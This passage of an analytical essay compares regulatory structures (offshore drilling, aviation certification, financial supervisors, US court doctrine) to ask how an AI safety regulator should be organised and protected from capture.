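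Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, gives further reasons to doubt that collecting revenue caused these failures. The revenue staff were mostly accountants and business graduates in Colorado, while the engineers and inspectors worked near the Gulf. A notorious scandal involved a group of about 50 people on the revenue side, where employees accepted gifts from oil companies and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The fees that supplemented the agency's budget came from leases that weren't yet producing oil, so the agency would have earned more by delaying the companies than by hurrying them.

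Carrigan puts more weight on politics. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS employees testified at 22 congressional hearings on offshore regulation. Over the next 14 years they testified at only one, which was mainly about drilling on land. Congress waived royalties to encourage drilling in deep water before the technology to do so safely was available. Presidents from both parties wanted more drilling, and by March 2010 more Americans gave priority to energy production than to the environment. Middlebury's *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf expected when it hurried the permits along.

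This evidence makes a stronger case against blaming the revenue mission than against blaming the leasing mission. Leasing and safety belonged to the same offshore division, and Salazar's plan described their work as "tightly interconnected". Staff who wanted a lease to succeed could easily have influenced colleagues who inspected the rig. Carrigan's account of political pressure is convincing, but an agency with no leases to sell might have resisted some of that pressure.

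The rules issued after the spill support his emphasis on politics, though. In October 2010, the government set stricter requirements for wells and blowout preventers. It also made companies adopt safety management plans, which the agency had been discussing with the industry since the early 1990s. MMS's temporary successor wrote both rules while it was still responsible for leasing as well as safety, much as MMS had been. But the public was now watching, and the administration had asked Congress for a much larger budget.

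Leasing and safety were not finally separated until late 2011, years after Britain and Norway had separated them. Even then, the two new bureaus shared a computer system and an office in New Orleans, and planners identified 49 ways they depended on each other. Carrigan considers the break-up largely symbolic. That makes it a poor test of what a real separation would have achieved.

In 2026 the Trump administration merged the two bureaus back into one, the Marine Minerals Administration. AP reported in *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum promised better coordination and the same safety standards, and that an industry association blamed the bureaus' overlap for inconsistencies and delays. Burgum signed the merger order in July. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that people who had investigated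 offshore regulation after the 2010 spill warned that the merger could harm safety.

Revenue collection will stay in a separate office, according to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026). The merger therefore reunites the two missions whose combination is hardest to defend on Carrigan's evidence, while leaving out revenue collection, which seems to have done little harm when combined with them. The timing adds to the risk, because a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades (Schuler, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, 2026), which gives the new agency an easily measured target.

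Japan separated nuclear safety regulation from promotion more clearly after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Its nuclear safety agency had belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. In 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The new body wrote tougher standards and required existing reactors to meet them before restarting. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2017) disputes the common view that conflicting missions explain Fukushima, the Gulf spill and the American housing crash. The Japanese reform can't settle whether conflicting missions were to blame, since the ministry, the law and public opinion all changed at about the same time.

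### AI safety in a commerce ministry

Several governments have placed their AI safety work in departments that also promote the industry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a prominent voice on AI risk, advised Canada's parliament against such an arrangement. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he noted that the country's innovation ministry exists to grow the economy through technology, whereas governing AI also involves harms, national security and foreign affairs. He thought it would be "healthier" if the responsible body didn't sit under any single ministry, but admitted he didn't know how to arrange that.

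Bengio's argument against a ministry with one dominant mission doesn't quite amount to an argument for a regulator with safety as its only goal. A body that answered to several ministries might escape the pressure for growth but still be unsure whether to put national security or public safety first. Carrigan's research on agencies suggests that such a body would need a clear order of priorities from the start.

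One reply to Bengio is that safety officials should take part in making economic policy. If a commerce ministry offers a developer cheap electricity for a data centre, safety officials in the same ministry might hear about the offer early enough to add a condition, such as access to the logs of the developer's internal tests. An outside regulator might hear about it only from press reports. In *Clarity or collaboration*, this kind of coordination can make a combined agency the better choice.

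The reply is strongest for a team that tests models and gives advice, and much weaker once somebody can refuse a release. The minister who announced the data centre in spring might have to approve a decision in autumn that leaves it half empty. The minister would then be supporting and restraining the same company, the combination that Carrigan found most damaging. Putting the safety staff in a separate office with their own director would reduce everyday confusion, as it seems to have done for the revenue staff at MMS, but both offices would still report to the minister.

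American wildlife law offers a way to make a commerce ministry consider safety without putting safety under the commerce minister. Before a federal agency does something that might harm an endangered species, it must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which gives an opinion on the likely harm. Carrigan and Poole describe this as a way to protect a goal that the first agency might neglect. A government could require its commerce ministry to get an opinion from a separate AI safety regulator before subsidising a developer or buying its models. The regulator would need to hear about each deal while the ministry could still change the terms.

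## Who else shapes the doctrine: industry, politicians and courts

Even a regulator with its own specialists and safety as its only goal would depend on outsiders. Developers would supply most of its evidence, politicians would choose its leaders and set its budget, and judges would decide what its statute means. General regulators depend on the same groups, so a dedicated regulator would be worse off only if those groups had more influence over it because it deals only with AI.

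### How an industry captures its regulator

An industry can usually capture its regulator through lobbying, without bribes. Suppose a rule on isolating AI agents would cost five developers $10 million a year each and save 100 million people $1 a year each. The public would gain twice as much as the developers would lose. But each developer has a reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while almost nobody will write a letter to save a dollar. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries use this kind of advantage to get regulation that mainly benefits them.

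Developers can also influence officials without lobbying. They decide which tests to run and how to describe the results, and officials who can't repeat the tests have to rely on the developers' account. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Officials who spend years talking to the same engineers may also come to share their view of which risks are normal. That is probably the hardest kind of capture to detect, because the officials believe the reasons they give for their decisions.

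Hanretty and Koop (2017), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, call capture "much more likely" when a regulator covers a single sector, though they didn't test this. The claim makes sense, because the skills of an AI regulator's staff would be worth most to the few companies they regulate, whereas someone who leaves a consumer authority can work for a bank or a retailer. The AI regulator's staff would also meet those companies every week and seldom hear from anyone else.

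One reply is that a dedicated regulator is easier to watch. Journalists and safety groups would know which agency to follow, and a lenient decision that might go unnoticed among a consumer authority's many other cases would be news. But people don't keep watching for long. In the years before the Gulf oil spill, Congress almost stopped questioning the offshore drilling agency's staff about regulation.

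### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a good test of both arguments because it specialises in one industry, has decades of experience, and can keep an airliner out of service by refusing to certify it. It is an imperfect example of a dedicated regulator, since it also runs air traffic control and once had a mandate to promote aviation.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, an update of a plane it had first certified in 1967. The MAX's new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made the software push the nose down more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way less than five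 months later. The crashes killed 346 people on board.

The FAA had delegated part of the certification to Boeing, so some Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that the arrangement didn't make these employees independent enough. The FAA's own engineers struggled to balance certifying Boeing's planes with overseeing the company, and the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

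The auditors also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so the failure was partly one of doctrine. When a manufacturer updates an old design, the FAA's Changed Product Rule lets officials concentrate on the changes and the parts they affect. The manufacturer can also ask for an exception from a newer standard if meeting it would be impractical.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing won one of these exceptions. Since 1982, most newly certified airliners have had an alerting system that helps pilots decide which fault to deal with first. In June 2012 a Boeing employee gave a presentation warning that installing one on the MAX could cause delays, add considerable expense and require extra pilot training. The plan was to persuade the FAA that the gain in safety didn't justify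 the cost. Boeing's finance staff would help "structure our cost story", and the presenter wanted support from the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. The FAA granted the exception. Some experts think the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both MAX crashes.

The problem is that the company with the most to gain supplied much of the evidence on both cost and safety, and its own employees checked that evidence for the FAA. Considering cost is not in itself a sign of capture, since the NRC's backfit rule requires its officials to do the same.

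The official inquiries into the 737 MAX crashes disagreed about the cause. Democratic staff on the House committee wrote its report, which blamed "regulatory capture". Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the Changed Product Rule worked for separate changes but neglected their combined effects and how pilots would cope with them. Experts told a committee appointed by the transportation secretary that certifying the MAX as a new design wouldn't have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

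I think ignorance explains at least as much as favouritism, since officials can't knowingly go easy on a danger they don't understand. But they were ignorant partly because they relied on Boeing to explain its own software, and a captured regulator has less reason to check what a company tells it.

Public attention didn't end the problem either. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether the grounded 737 MAX could fly again. Foreign regulators were a more useful check, since China and the EU grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

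In late 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA more control over the employees who act for it. In 2021 the chairman of the House Transportation Committee promised to press the agency to implement the act "without delay". The act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern alerting system, but in 2022 Congress exempted two more versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations. Two were still open in June 2026, including one to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology and exceptions.

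### What this means for AI developers and their regulators

An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate. The EU's AI Office can't match developers' salaries, so it would be convenient to let a developer's safety team certify that developer's models.

One safeguard is for the regulator to repeat some of the tests. Suppose a developer reports 50 test results, five of them false. A regulator that repeats five tests, chosen at random, has a 42% chance of catching at least one false result. If it repeats 15, the chance is 85%. Repeating tests would discourage lying, but it wouldn't reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for. MCAS was closer to that kind of problem.

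Competition between developers could help an AI regulator. Boeing is the only American manufacturer of large airliners, but several companies build frontier models. The regulator could ask one developer why a rival's safeguards were stronger, and the rival might willingly explain the difference. However, all developers benefit from weaker rules. The FAA could at least compare Boeing's claims with decades of its own doctrine, while a new AI regulator would probably borrow its early tests from the industry.

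General regulators would still depend on developers for information if they shared the work, and might depend on them more, because industry regulators tend to know little about the models. A dedicated regulator is more exposed to capture, because its officials may want jobs with developers or come to share their outlook, but it would be harder to mislead if it could run its own tests. Legislators could reduce the influence of future jobs by making officials wait before joining a developer, though that would also make officials harder to recruit.

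### Does independence from politicians improve decisions?

A regulator may need protection from politicians as well as from companies. A minister might sincerely promise strict testing, then want to waive it just before an election for a developer about to open a data centre. If developers expect this, they have less reason to prepare for the tests. Handing the decision to officials whom the minister can't easily dismiss makes the promise more believable.

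Hanretty and Koop looked for evidence that independence improves regulators' work. They studied competition authorities in 30 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, excluding those that were part of a ministry. They measured formal independence using 18 features of the law, such as how long the head's term lasts and whether politicians can overturn decisions. They used 11 other features to measure accountability to politicians, such as duties to submit budgets and annual reports.

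They compared these measures with the one-to-five-star ratings that the trade publication *Global Competition Review* gave the authorities for 2005 to 2014. The ratings combined its editors' judgement with a survey, answered mainly by lawyers and economists who dealt with the authorities. The criteria included whether an authority clarified grey areas of the law instead of settling too many cases informally, so the ratings partly reflect how well an authority makes doctrine.

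The statistical model treats quality as a hidden score and estimates how high the score must be for each extra half star. It also adjusts for the authority's size, experience and powers, how effective the country's government is, and whether the country belongs to the EU. When everything was average, an authority had a 20% chance of getting at least four stars. In the preferred version of the model, Hanretty and Koop found that:

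- moving to the top fifth for independence raised the chance to just over 40%;
- moving to the top fifth for legal powers had a similar effect;
- moving to the top fifth for accountability lowered it to 11.6%.

The accountability result is less reliable than the other two because it wasn't statistically significant in every version of the model. Hanretty and Koop conclude only that accountability duties didn't seem to help. Those duties were mostly routine paperwork, so the finding isn't evidence against making a regulator explain a particular decision or defend it in court.

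The study also bears on whether a regulator should be dedicated. Some of the authorities had other work, such as consumer protection, so Hanretty and Koop tested whether the share of staff working on competition mattered. They found no significant effect, but the estimate was 0.34 on the hidden scale with a standard error of 0.50, which is compatible with a large benefit or some harm. The total number of competition staff did matter, so an AI team of 200 inside a general regulator might do better than a dedicated body of 40.

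I would treat the doubling as suggestive. Only about one in seven of the invited experts answered the survey, and many of them probably worked for companies under investigation. Countries that care about competition may also give their authorities both independence and good staff. There are clear exceptions too, such as Germany's Federal Cartel Office, which rose from four stars to five despite well below average formal independence, perhaps because German politicians leave it alone in practice.

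### Regulators whom a president can dismiss

In the United States, Congress can no longer give most regulators the protection from dismissal that contributes to these scores. The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. The majority held that executive power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies.

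The president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Supreme Court makes an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator couldn't claim. General safety regulators are just as exposed. The Court had already let Trump remove members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

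Congress could perhaps still give secure terms to the members of an AI advisory board, because the board would have no executive power. American legislators therefore have to choose between giving a regulator powers and giving its leaders secure terms, two of the features that seemed to help competition authorities most.

The justices in the majority didn't see this as a loss, arguing that officials who are free from the president often become more obedient to Congress instead, and that voters can hold a president responsible for bad regulation. The offshore drilling agency gives the first argument some support, since members of Congress from the Gulf wanted quick permits. The second argument is weaker for AI safety, because if a president weakens a test today, a resulting accident might not happen until long after the next election.

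The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit a president's control. Congress could require four votes out of five on a commission where the president's party may hold only three seats, or it could set a quorum. But a president can dismiss the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty, and then the commission can't act. This would block every release if the law requires developers to get approval first, whereas a regulator that can only punish companies afterwards, as the FTC does, would be unable to punish them.

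Existing doctrine wouldn't disappear when a president replaced the commissioners. The new commissioners would have to follow the usual procedures to repeal a rule and give reasons for abandoning a precedent. But they could start this work on their first day, whereas FTC commissioners once served fixed seven-year terms and a new president had to wait for seats to open. The Court also left it unclear how far civil service protections for ordinary staff will survive. Those protections may matter more to doctrine than the commissioners' terms, since the staff usually remember why the regulator adopted a test.

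### Abolishing or renaming a small body

Politicians can also change a regulator without dismissing anyone. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No statute fixed either body's name or purpose, so ministers and officials could make the changes themselves. A regulator created by statute would be harder to alter, but Congress could still abolish it or divide its powers among other agencies.

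A new single-purpose regulator is probably easier to abolish than an old general one. If politicians abolished the FTC to end its AI work, they would also end its work on scams and mergers, and the people who depend on that work would object. An AI regulator's natural defenders would be safety groups and a public that might not have noticed any benefit from it yet. But politicians can close an AI team inside a general regulator by moving its staff to other work, and hardly anyone outside would notice.

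A regulator's age and allies seem to matter more to its survival than whether it has a single subject. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railways and abolished it in 1995. By then it had taken on other industries and had a reputation for protecting them from competition. A regulator can last a long time if the industry likes it, but people who want good safety doctrine don't want it to last for that reason.

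### Judges who read the statute for themselves

The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges no longer have to accept a regulator's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Suppose Congress forbids developers to "release" an agent without approval, and the regulator decides that connecting an untested agent to the internet during an internal test counts as a release. A judge must now find the best reading, and may conclude that "release" means letting customers use the agent. The law would then not cover breaches like those of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

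Judges may still find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive, especially if it rests on technical knowledge or the agency has held it for a long time. They also remain fairly deferential to agencies on facts and policy. If the statute clearly covers the test and the dispute is about whether sandbox results are good enough evidence, the regulator's expertise matters a lot. So *Loper Bright* makes specialists somewhat less valuable, but mostly on questions where knowing about machine learning was never much help.

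The ruling could also make the doctrine less consistent. Regional courts can disagree about the meaning of "release", as they once did about patents, so even a single AI regulator might have to apply different rules in Texas and New York. Once the Supreme Court has chosen a reading, the doctrine becomes more durable, because a new president's appointees can't replace that reading with another reasonable one, as they often could under *Chevron*. But officials also can't update it when agents change.

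Congress can avoid much of this by defining "release" itself, or by explicitly authorising the regulator to define it. *Loper Bright* allows such delegation. Judges then check whether the regulator stayed within its authority and gave good reasons, without choosing the definition themselves.

Courts can also stop a regulator from stretching an old law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power. In January 2022, for example, the Supreme Court blocked a rule that would have made large employers require about 84 million workers to get a Covid vaccine or take weekly tests. The workplace safety agency had based the rule on a 1970 law, which the majority thought covered the dangers of the workplace but not a danger that people faced everywhere.

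The FTC would be in a similar position if it used its old power over unfair practices to require a licence for every frontier model. A developer could argue that Congress was unlikely to have granted control of a whole industry through a general consumer law. A case against one company for misleading customers about its safety tests would be much more likely to hold up in court, because the FTC has brought such cases for decades. General regulators can therefore build AI doctrine from small cases like this, but they risk losing if they try to control whether a model may exist.

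American tobacco regulation shows how a new statute can give an existing agency the authority it lacks. In 1996 the FDA tried to restrict the sale and marketing of cigarettes under its existing power over drugs and medical devices. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that Congress hadn't given it authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority in 2009, and the FDA has regulated cigarettes ever since. A dedicated AI regulator would need a statute before it could bind anyone, so creating one would force Congress to legislate. But Congress could give the FTC the same powers by statute, and a new agency with only a vague instruction to make AI safe might lose the same court cases.

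## When financial regulators were merged and split

Governments have merged and split financial regulators often enough for researchers to measure some of the results. The usual merger creates an integrated supervisor, a single agency that oversees banks, insurers and securities firms. It resembles a dedicated AI regulator because one set of officials interprets the rules for companies that used to answer to separate authorities. But it covers a wider range of businesses than any agency it replaced, so its history is also evidence about general regulators.

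### Britain's single regulator

From 1997, Britain replaced ten supervisory bodies with a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority, or FSA (Čihák and Podpiera, *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, 2006). A common argument for such mergers was that large financial groups had begun to sell loans, insurance and investments together. A bank supervisor and an insurance supervisor could each approve their part of a group without noticing that both parts were exposed to the same property market. A group could also move a product into whichever subsidiary faced the lightest rules.

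The same reform took bank supervision away from the Bank of England, the central bank. The Bank remained the lender of last resort, so it could still lend to banks in an emergency. In *Unification versus Separation of Regulatory Institutions*, Foarta and Sugaya (2017) quote a textbook's explanation that the change was meant to stop the central bank from being too accommodating to weak banks. A central bank that also supervises might rescue a failing bank partly to hide its own poor supervision.

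In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that the FSA supervised. Critics said the FSA had concentrated on how firms treated their customers and neglected banks' solvency. That would fit the multitask model, since customers complain when a firm sells them the wrong pension, but hardly anyone complains about a bank's funding until it runs short.

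In 2009 the FSA's Turner Review considered whether to tie bank supervision more closely to the central bank's lending. It saw benefits but warned that "this can reduce supervisory discipline" (quoted by Foarta and Sugaya). In 2013 the government nonetheless made that link by returning responsibility for the soundness of banks to the Bank of England. A new Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became responsible for how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Foarta and Sugaya report that the main reason people gave for the change was the lack of shared information between the FSA and the Bank during the crisis. Their source is a *Financial Times* blog post from 2007, so it is better evidence of the complaint than of why the government acted six years later.

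Britain's reforms are poor evidence on whether to merge regulators because each one changed two things. In 1997 Britain merged the regulators of different financial industries and also moved bank supervision out of the central bank. In 2013 it separated oversight of firms' soundness from oversight of their conduct and also moved bank supervision back to the central bank. Northern Rock's failure therefore has several possible explanations. The FSA may have had too many goals or too little contact with the central bank, or it may have supervised badly, but no worse than ten separate regulators would have. The United States kept several bank regulators and also had a banking crisis.

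However, the government divided the work by goal instead of going back to a separate authority for each industry. An equivalent for AI would be one body that decides whether a model is safe enough to release and another that deals with companies that use AI to mislead customers.

### A smaller merger under way

Britain is now merging financial regulators again. The government wants to abolish the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) and give its work to the FCA. The PSR oversees the networks that move money between accounts, including the major card schemes. Businesses had complained about dealing with three financial regulators, according to American Banker's *UK government rolls Payments Systems Regulator into FCA*, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer presented the change as a way to help economic growth.

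The PSR was already a subsidiary of the FCA and shared some of its office space, according to Finextra's *UK Government confirms plans to scrap Payment Systems Regulator*, but the merger could still change the PSR's doctrine. The PSR works mainly by issuing directions (instructions to participants in a payment system), while the FCA usually writes general rules. Linklaters' *UK consults on closing the Payment Systems Regulator* lists the choice between directions and rules among the questions the Treasury left open. The Treasury was also considering new objectives for the FCA that would reflect the PSR's own. Without these objectives, officials might keep all of the PSR's powers but use them for different ends.

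The Treasury confirmed the plan to merge the PSR into the FCA in April 2026, while it was still choosing between legislative designs, according to A&O Shearman's *HMT consultation response on consolidating the UK PSR within the UK FCA* (2026). By August, a bill before Parliament included the PSR's abolition. Some PSR staff had already moved to the FCA and were doing PSR work from their new teams, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026). The PSR keeps its statutory powers until the law changes. It is much too early to see any effect on the quality of its decisions.

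### Grading integrated supervisors

Comparing many countries avoids relying on one country's history. Čihák and Podpiera, two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used grades from assessments of how well countries followed international standards for financial supervision. The IMF and the World Bank organised most of these assessments. Assessors graded a country's compliance with each principle in a standard from 1 (noncompliant) to 4 (compliant). The banking standard has 25 principles, and Čihák and Podpiera counted the six parts of the first principle separately, so a country's total could range from 30 to 120.

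They had banking grades for 65 countries, mostly from 2000 to 2002, and 12 of those countries had an integrated supervisor. On average the 12 scored about 14 points higher than the rest. But they also tended to be richer and to have better regulation in general, so the researchers adjusted for those differences:

| Adjustment | Lead of integrated supervisors, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
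| None | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| General quality of regulation | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Income per person | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Both | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Once the comparison adjusts for income, the advantage in banking is no larger than its standard error. Differences in income could therefore explain most of the unadjusted advantage.

The results were somewhat better for insurance and securities. For 36 countries, the researchers had assessments of all three industries, and they divided each industry's standard into four aspects, such as the regulator's independence and its inspection practices, which gave 12 comparisons. After they adjusted for income, integrated supervisors scored higher in all 12, and the lead was statistically significant in four, none of them in banking. For example, integrated supervisors' practices in insurance scored 0.36 higher on the four-point scale. Three of the four results met only a lenient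 threshold for significance. If mergers made no difference, about one comparison in ten would still meet that threshold by chance, or roughly one of the 12, so four significant results are some evidence for integrated supervisors but not overwhelming evidence.

Čihák and Podpiera measured how consistent each country's grades were across the three industries using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If banking scores 3.5, insurance 3 and securities 2.5, the coefficient is about 0.17. After the adjustment for income, countries with integrated supervisors had an overall coefficient about 0.04 lower, which would narrow the scores in the example to about 3.4, 3 and 2.6. The clearest difference was in regulatory practices, such as inspection and enforcement.

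This modestly supports the claim that a single regulator treats similar companies more alike. Integrated supervisors scored at least as well in banking, so the consistency didn't seem to come from lowering the best regulator to the level of the others. *Integrated financial supervision* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2008), a follow-up covering 84 countries, again found higher quality in insurance and securities and more consistency across industries. It also found some support for the "twin peaks" arrangement, in which one agency watches the soundness of all financial firms and another watches their conduct. Britain adopted a version of this arrangement in 2013. The earlier study had counted twin peaks as a form of integration, so it can't show that combining both goals in the FSA worked well.

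### Did the mergers cause the better grades?

The researchers warn that their results don't show cause and effect. Better supervisors may be more likely to merge. Crises may also affect the choice. The World Bank's *The institutional structures of financial sector supervision* found that a country with more past financial crises is much more likely to integrate its supervisors. A government that has just been through a crisis will probably tighten its rules and hire better staff when it merges agencies, so the grades would rise for several reasons at once.

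High grades may not mean safer banks, although Podpiera had found in earlier work that countries with better banking grades had a smaller share of bad loans, which suggests that the grades measure something useful. Integration doesn't always prevent crises, since Norway merged its supervisors in 1986 and had a banking crisis from 1987 to 1993. Čihák and Podpiera didn't think the merger was a major cause, but they found no sign that crises were less frequent in countries with integrated supervisors.

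Merging agencies did not clearly save staff either. In 14 countries that merged their agencies between 1998 and 2002, the number of supervisors rose by an average of 16% from 1996 to 2003, compared with 23% across all 61 countries in the data. The difference was not statistically significant. Merged agencies may have taken on extra work, or the skills needed for banking and insurance may overlap less than people hoped. Pooling staff could save more in AI, where different regulators would test many of the same models.

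Mergers also have drawbacks. Australia combined its financial supervisors in 1998 without phasing in the change, and experienced people left. Their replacements knew less about each industry and had to supervise more than one kind of company. An official review in 2002 found that this reduced the quality of supervision for a time, with benefits expected later. A government that built an AI regulator out of teams from existing authorities would run the same risk, perhaps a greater one because AI developers pay so well.

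### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Comparisons between countries can't separate the effects of a regulator's behaviour from differences in the companies it supervises. American banking allows a much cleaner comparison, because state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-licensed banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied these banks in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and rate banks from 1, the best, to 5. The rating combines judgements about a bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, cash and exposure to market changes. A worse rating costs the bank money, for instance by raising its deposit insurance premiums.

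The rotation solves a problem that affects most research on regulators. If risky banks chose state supervision because they expected leniency, a simple comparison of ratings could not separate the banks' riskiness from the examiners' standards. Under the rotation, the law sets the schedule, so a bank might see a federal examiner in March 2003, a state examiner in March 2004 and a federal one again in March 2005. The bank has no reason to be healthier whenever the state's turn comes, so any consistent difference between its state and federal ratings should come from the examiners.

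Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly reversed this by upgrading more often. In the 2013 version of the study, which covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, the gap was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Under federal examiners, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners were due, which suggests that banks were preparing for stricter examinations.

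Some evidence suggests that the federal examiners' stricter ratings were more accurate. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid after the 2008 crisis. Banks with a larger gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to get into severe trouble later. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because lenient states may have differed from strict ones in other ways. The 2013 abstract states that inconsistency harms regulation, while the published abstract states only that it may.

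The study rejects the view that this arrangement is a useful division of labour, with a quick state check followed by a thorough federal one. Under such a division, examiners wouldn't undo each other's ratings, and the thorough examiner would be in charge when local conditions were bad. In fact, state examiners became even more lenient, compared with federal ones, when the local economy was weak. Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor the study considered. A shortage of money and skilled staff also contributed. Leniency showed no link to examiners' hopes of later jobs in banking, which suggests that this route to capture is less important than worries about AI officials' future jobs would imply.

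Both groups of examiners specialised in banks, so expertise alone doesn't produce consistent doctrine. A state official who closes a weak bank has to deal with the effect on local jobs. An AI regulator with excellent staff could face similar pressure.

The result is also a problem for percolation, which works best when regulators' errors are independent. State examiners' ratings leaned in a predictable direction, so adding more state examiners wouldn't have corrected the bias. The banking supervisors the researchers consulted generally knew of no benefit from the disagreement.

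A single national AI regulator would avoid the split between state and federal officials, but two teams within it could still interpret the same test differently. Managers could check for this by rotating teams between developers and comparing their decisions. The American schedule happened to allow a similar comparison between state and federal officials.

### Banks that could choose their regulator

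An American bank can also choose its regulator, because it can get its licence, or charter, from either a state or the federal government, and each kind brings different supervisors. According to the 2013 study, many commentators believe banks now choose mainly on cost and how accessible they expect the regulator to be. State banking departments often advertise their accessibility. JPMorgan Chase's main bank switched from a federal charter to a state one and back between 1996 and 2010.

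Until 2011, savings institutions that specialised in property loans, known as thrifts, could also operate under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Washington Mutual, a thrift with $300 billion in assets, was the sixth-largest American bank when it failed in September 2008, and it remains a standard example of what can go wrong when regulators disagree. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed action caused by inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. If JPMorgan Chase hadn't taken over Washington Mutual's assets, the failure would have used up the whole insurance fund.

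Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the remaining federal bank regulators took over its work the next year. *Reforming financial supervision and the role of central banks* argues that the financial crisis had discredited the idea that competition between regulators improves them. Supporters of competition had claimed that it removed unnecessary rules and let banks escape overbearing officials. It can do both, but a regulator that fears losing a bank may also drop a useful test.

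Abolishing the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) removed one lenient option, but banks can still choose between state and federal charters. The case does not show that every dedicated regulator becomes lenient, because the OTS's problems came more from lenders' ability to choose it than from its narrow focus.

AI developers could similarly choose their regulator if several authorities could approve the same agent. A developer might present the agent as office software to avoid a health regulator's stricter questions. A dedicated regulator with authority over every frontier model would prevent this within one country, but it couldn't stop the developer from launching abroad first.

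### Early warnings and weaker effort

Foarta and Sugaya model why a country might keep a regulator and an overseer separate even though they would learn more together. The regulator, such as a bank supervisor, works to prevent a crisis. The overseer, such as a central bank, can step in before anyone knows whether the crisis will happen. The overseer receives an early warning signal, which is sometimes wrong, only if the two belong to the same institution.

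Suppose that intervening costs 1, a crisis costs 4 and the signal is wrong 5% of the time. If the regulator's work gives a 90% chance of a good outcome, then out of 1,000 cases, 900 would turn out well and 100 would end in a crisis.

With separate bodies, the overseer never intervenes, because a 10% chance of losing 4 is better than a certain loss of 1. The 100 crises cause a total loss of 400, or 0.40 per case.

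With a unified body, the signal correctly warns of 95 of the 100 crises and gives 45 false alarms among the 900 good cases. The overseer intervenes 140 times, at a cost of 140. It misses five crises, which cost 20. The total is 160, or 0.16 per case. If q is the chance of a good outcome, the general formulas for this example are:

Separate cost = 4(1 − q)

Unified cost = [0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q] + 4 × 0.05(1 − q)

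Separation can match 0.16 only if it raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 96%. Separation might raise it somewhat by making the regulator work harder. The regulator cares about its reputation, which suffers after an intervention as well as after a crisis. In a unified body, 5% of the regulator's successes end in a false alarm, and the public never finds out that things would have gone well, so good work earns a little less credit.

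The regulator increases its effort, e, until the benefit of a little more effort equals the added burden. With separate bodies, this happens when q′(e) = c′(e), where q′ is how much a little more effort raises the chance of success and c′ is how much it adds to the regulator's burden. In a unified body, the condition is 0.95q′(e) = c′(e), so the reward for effort falls by only 5%.

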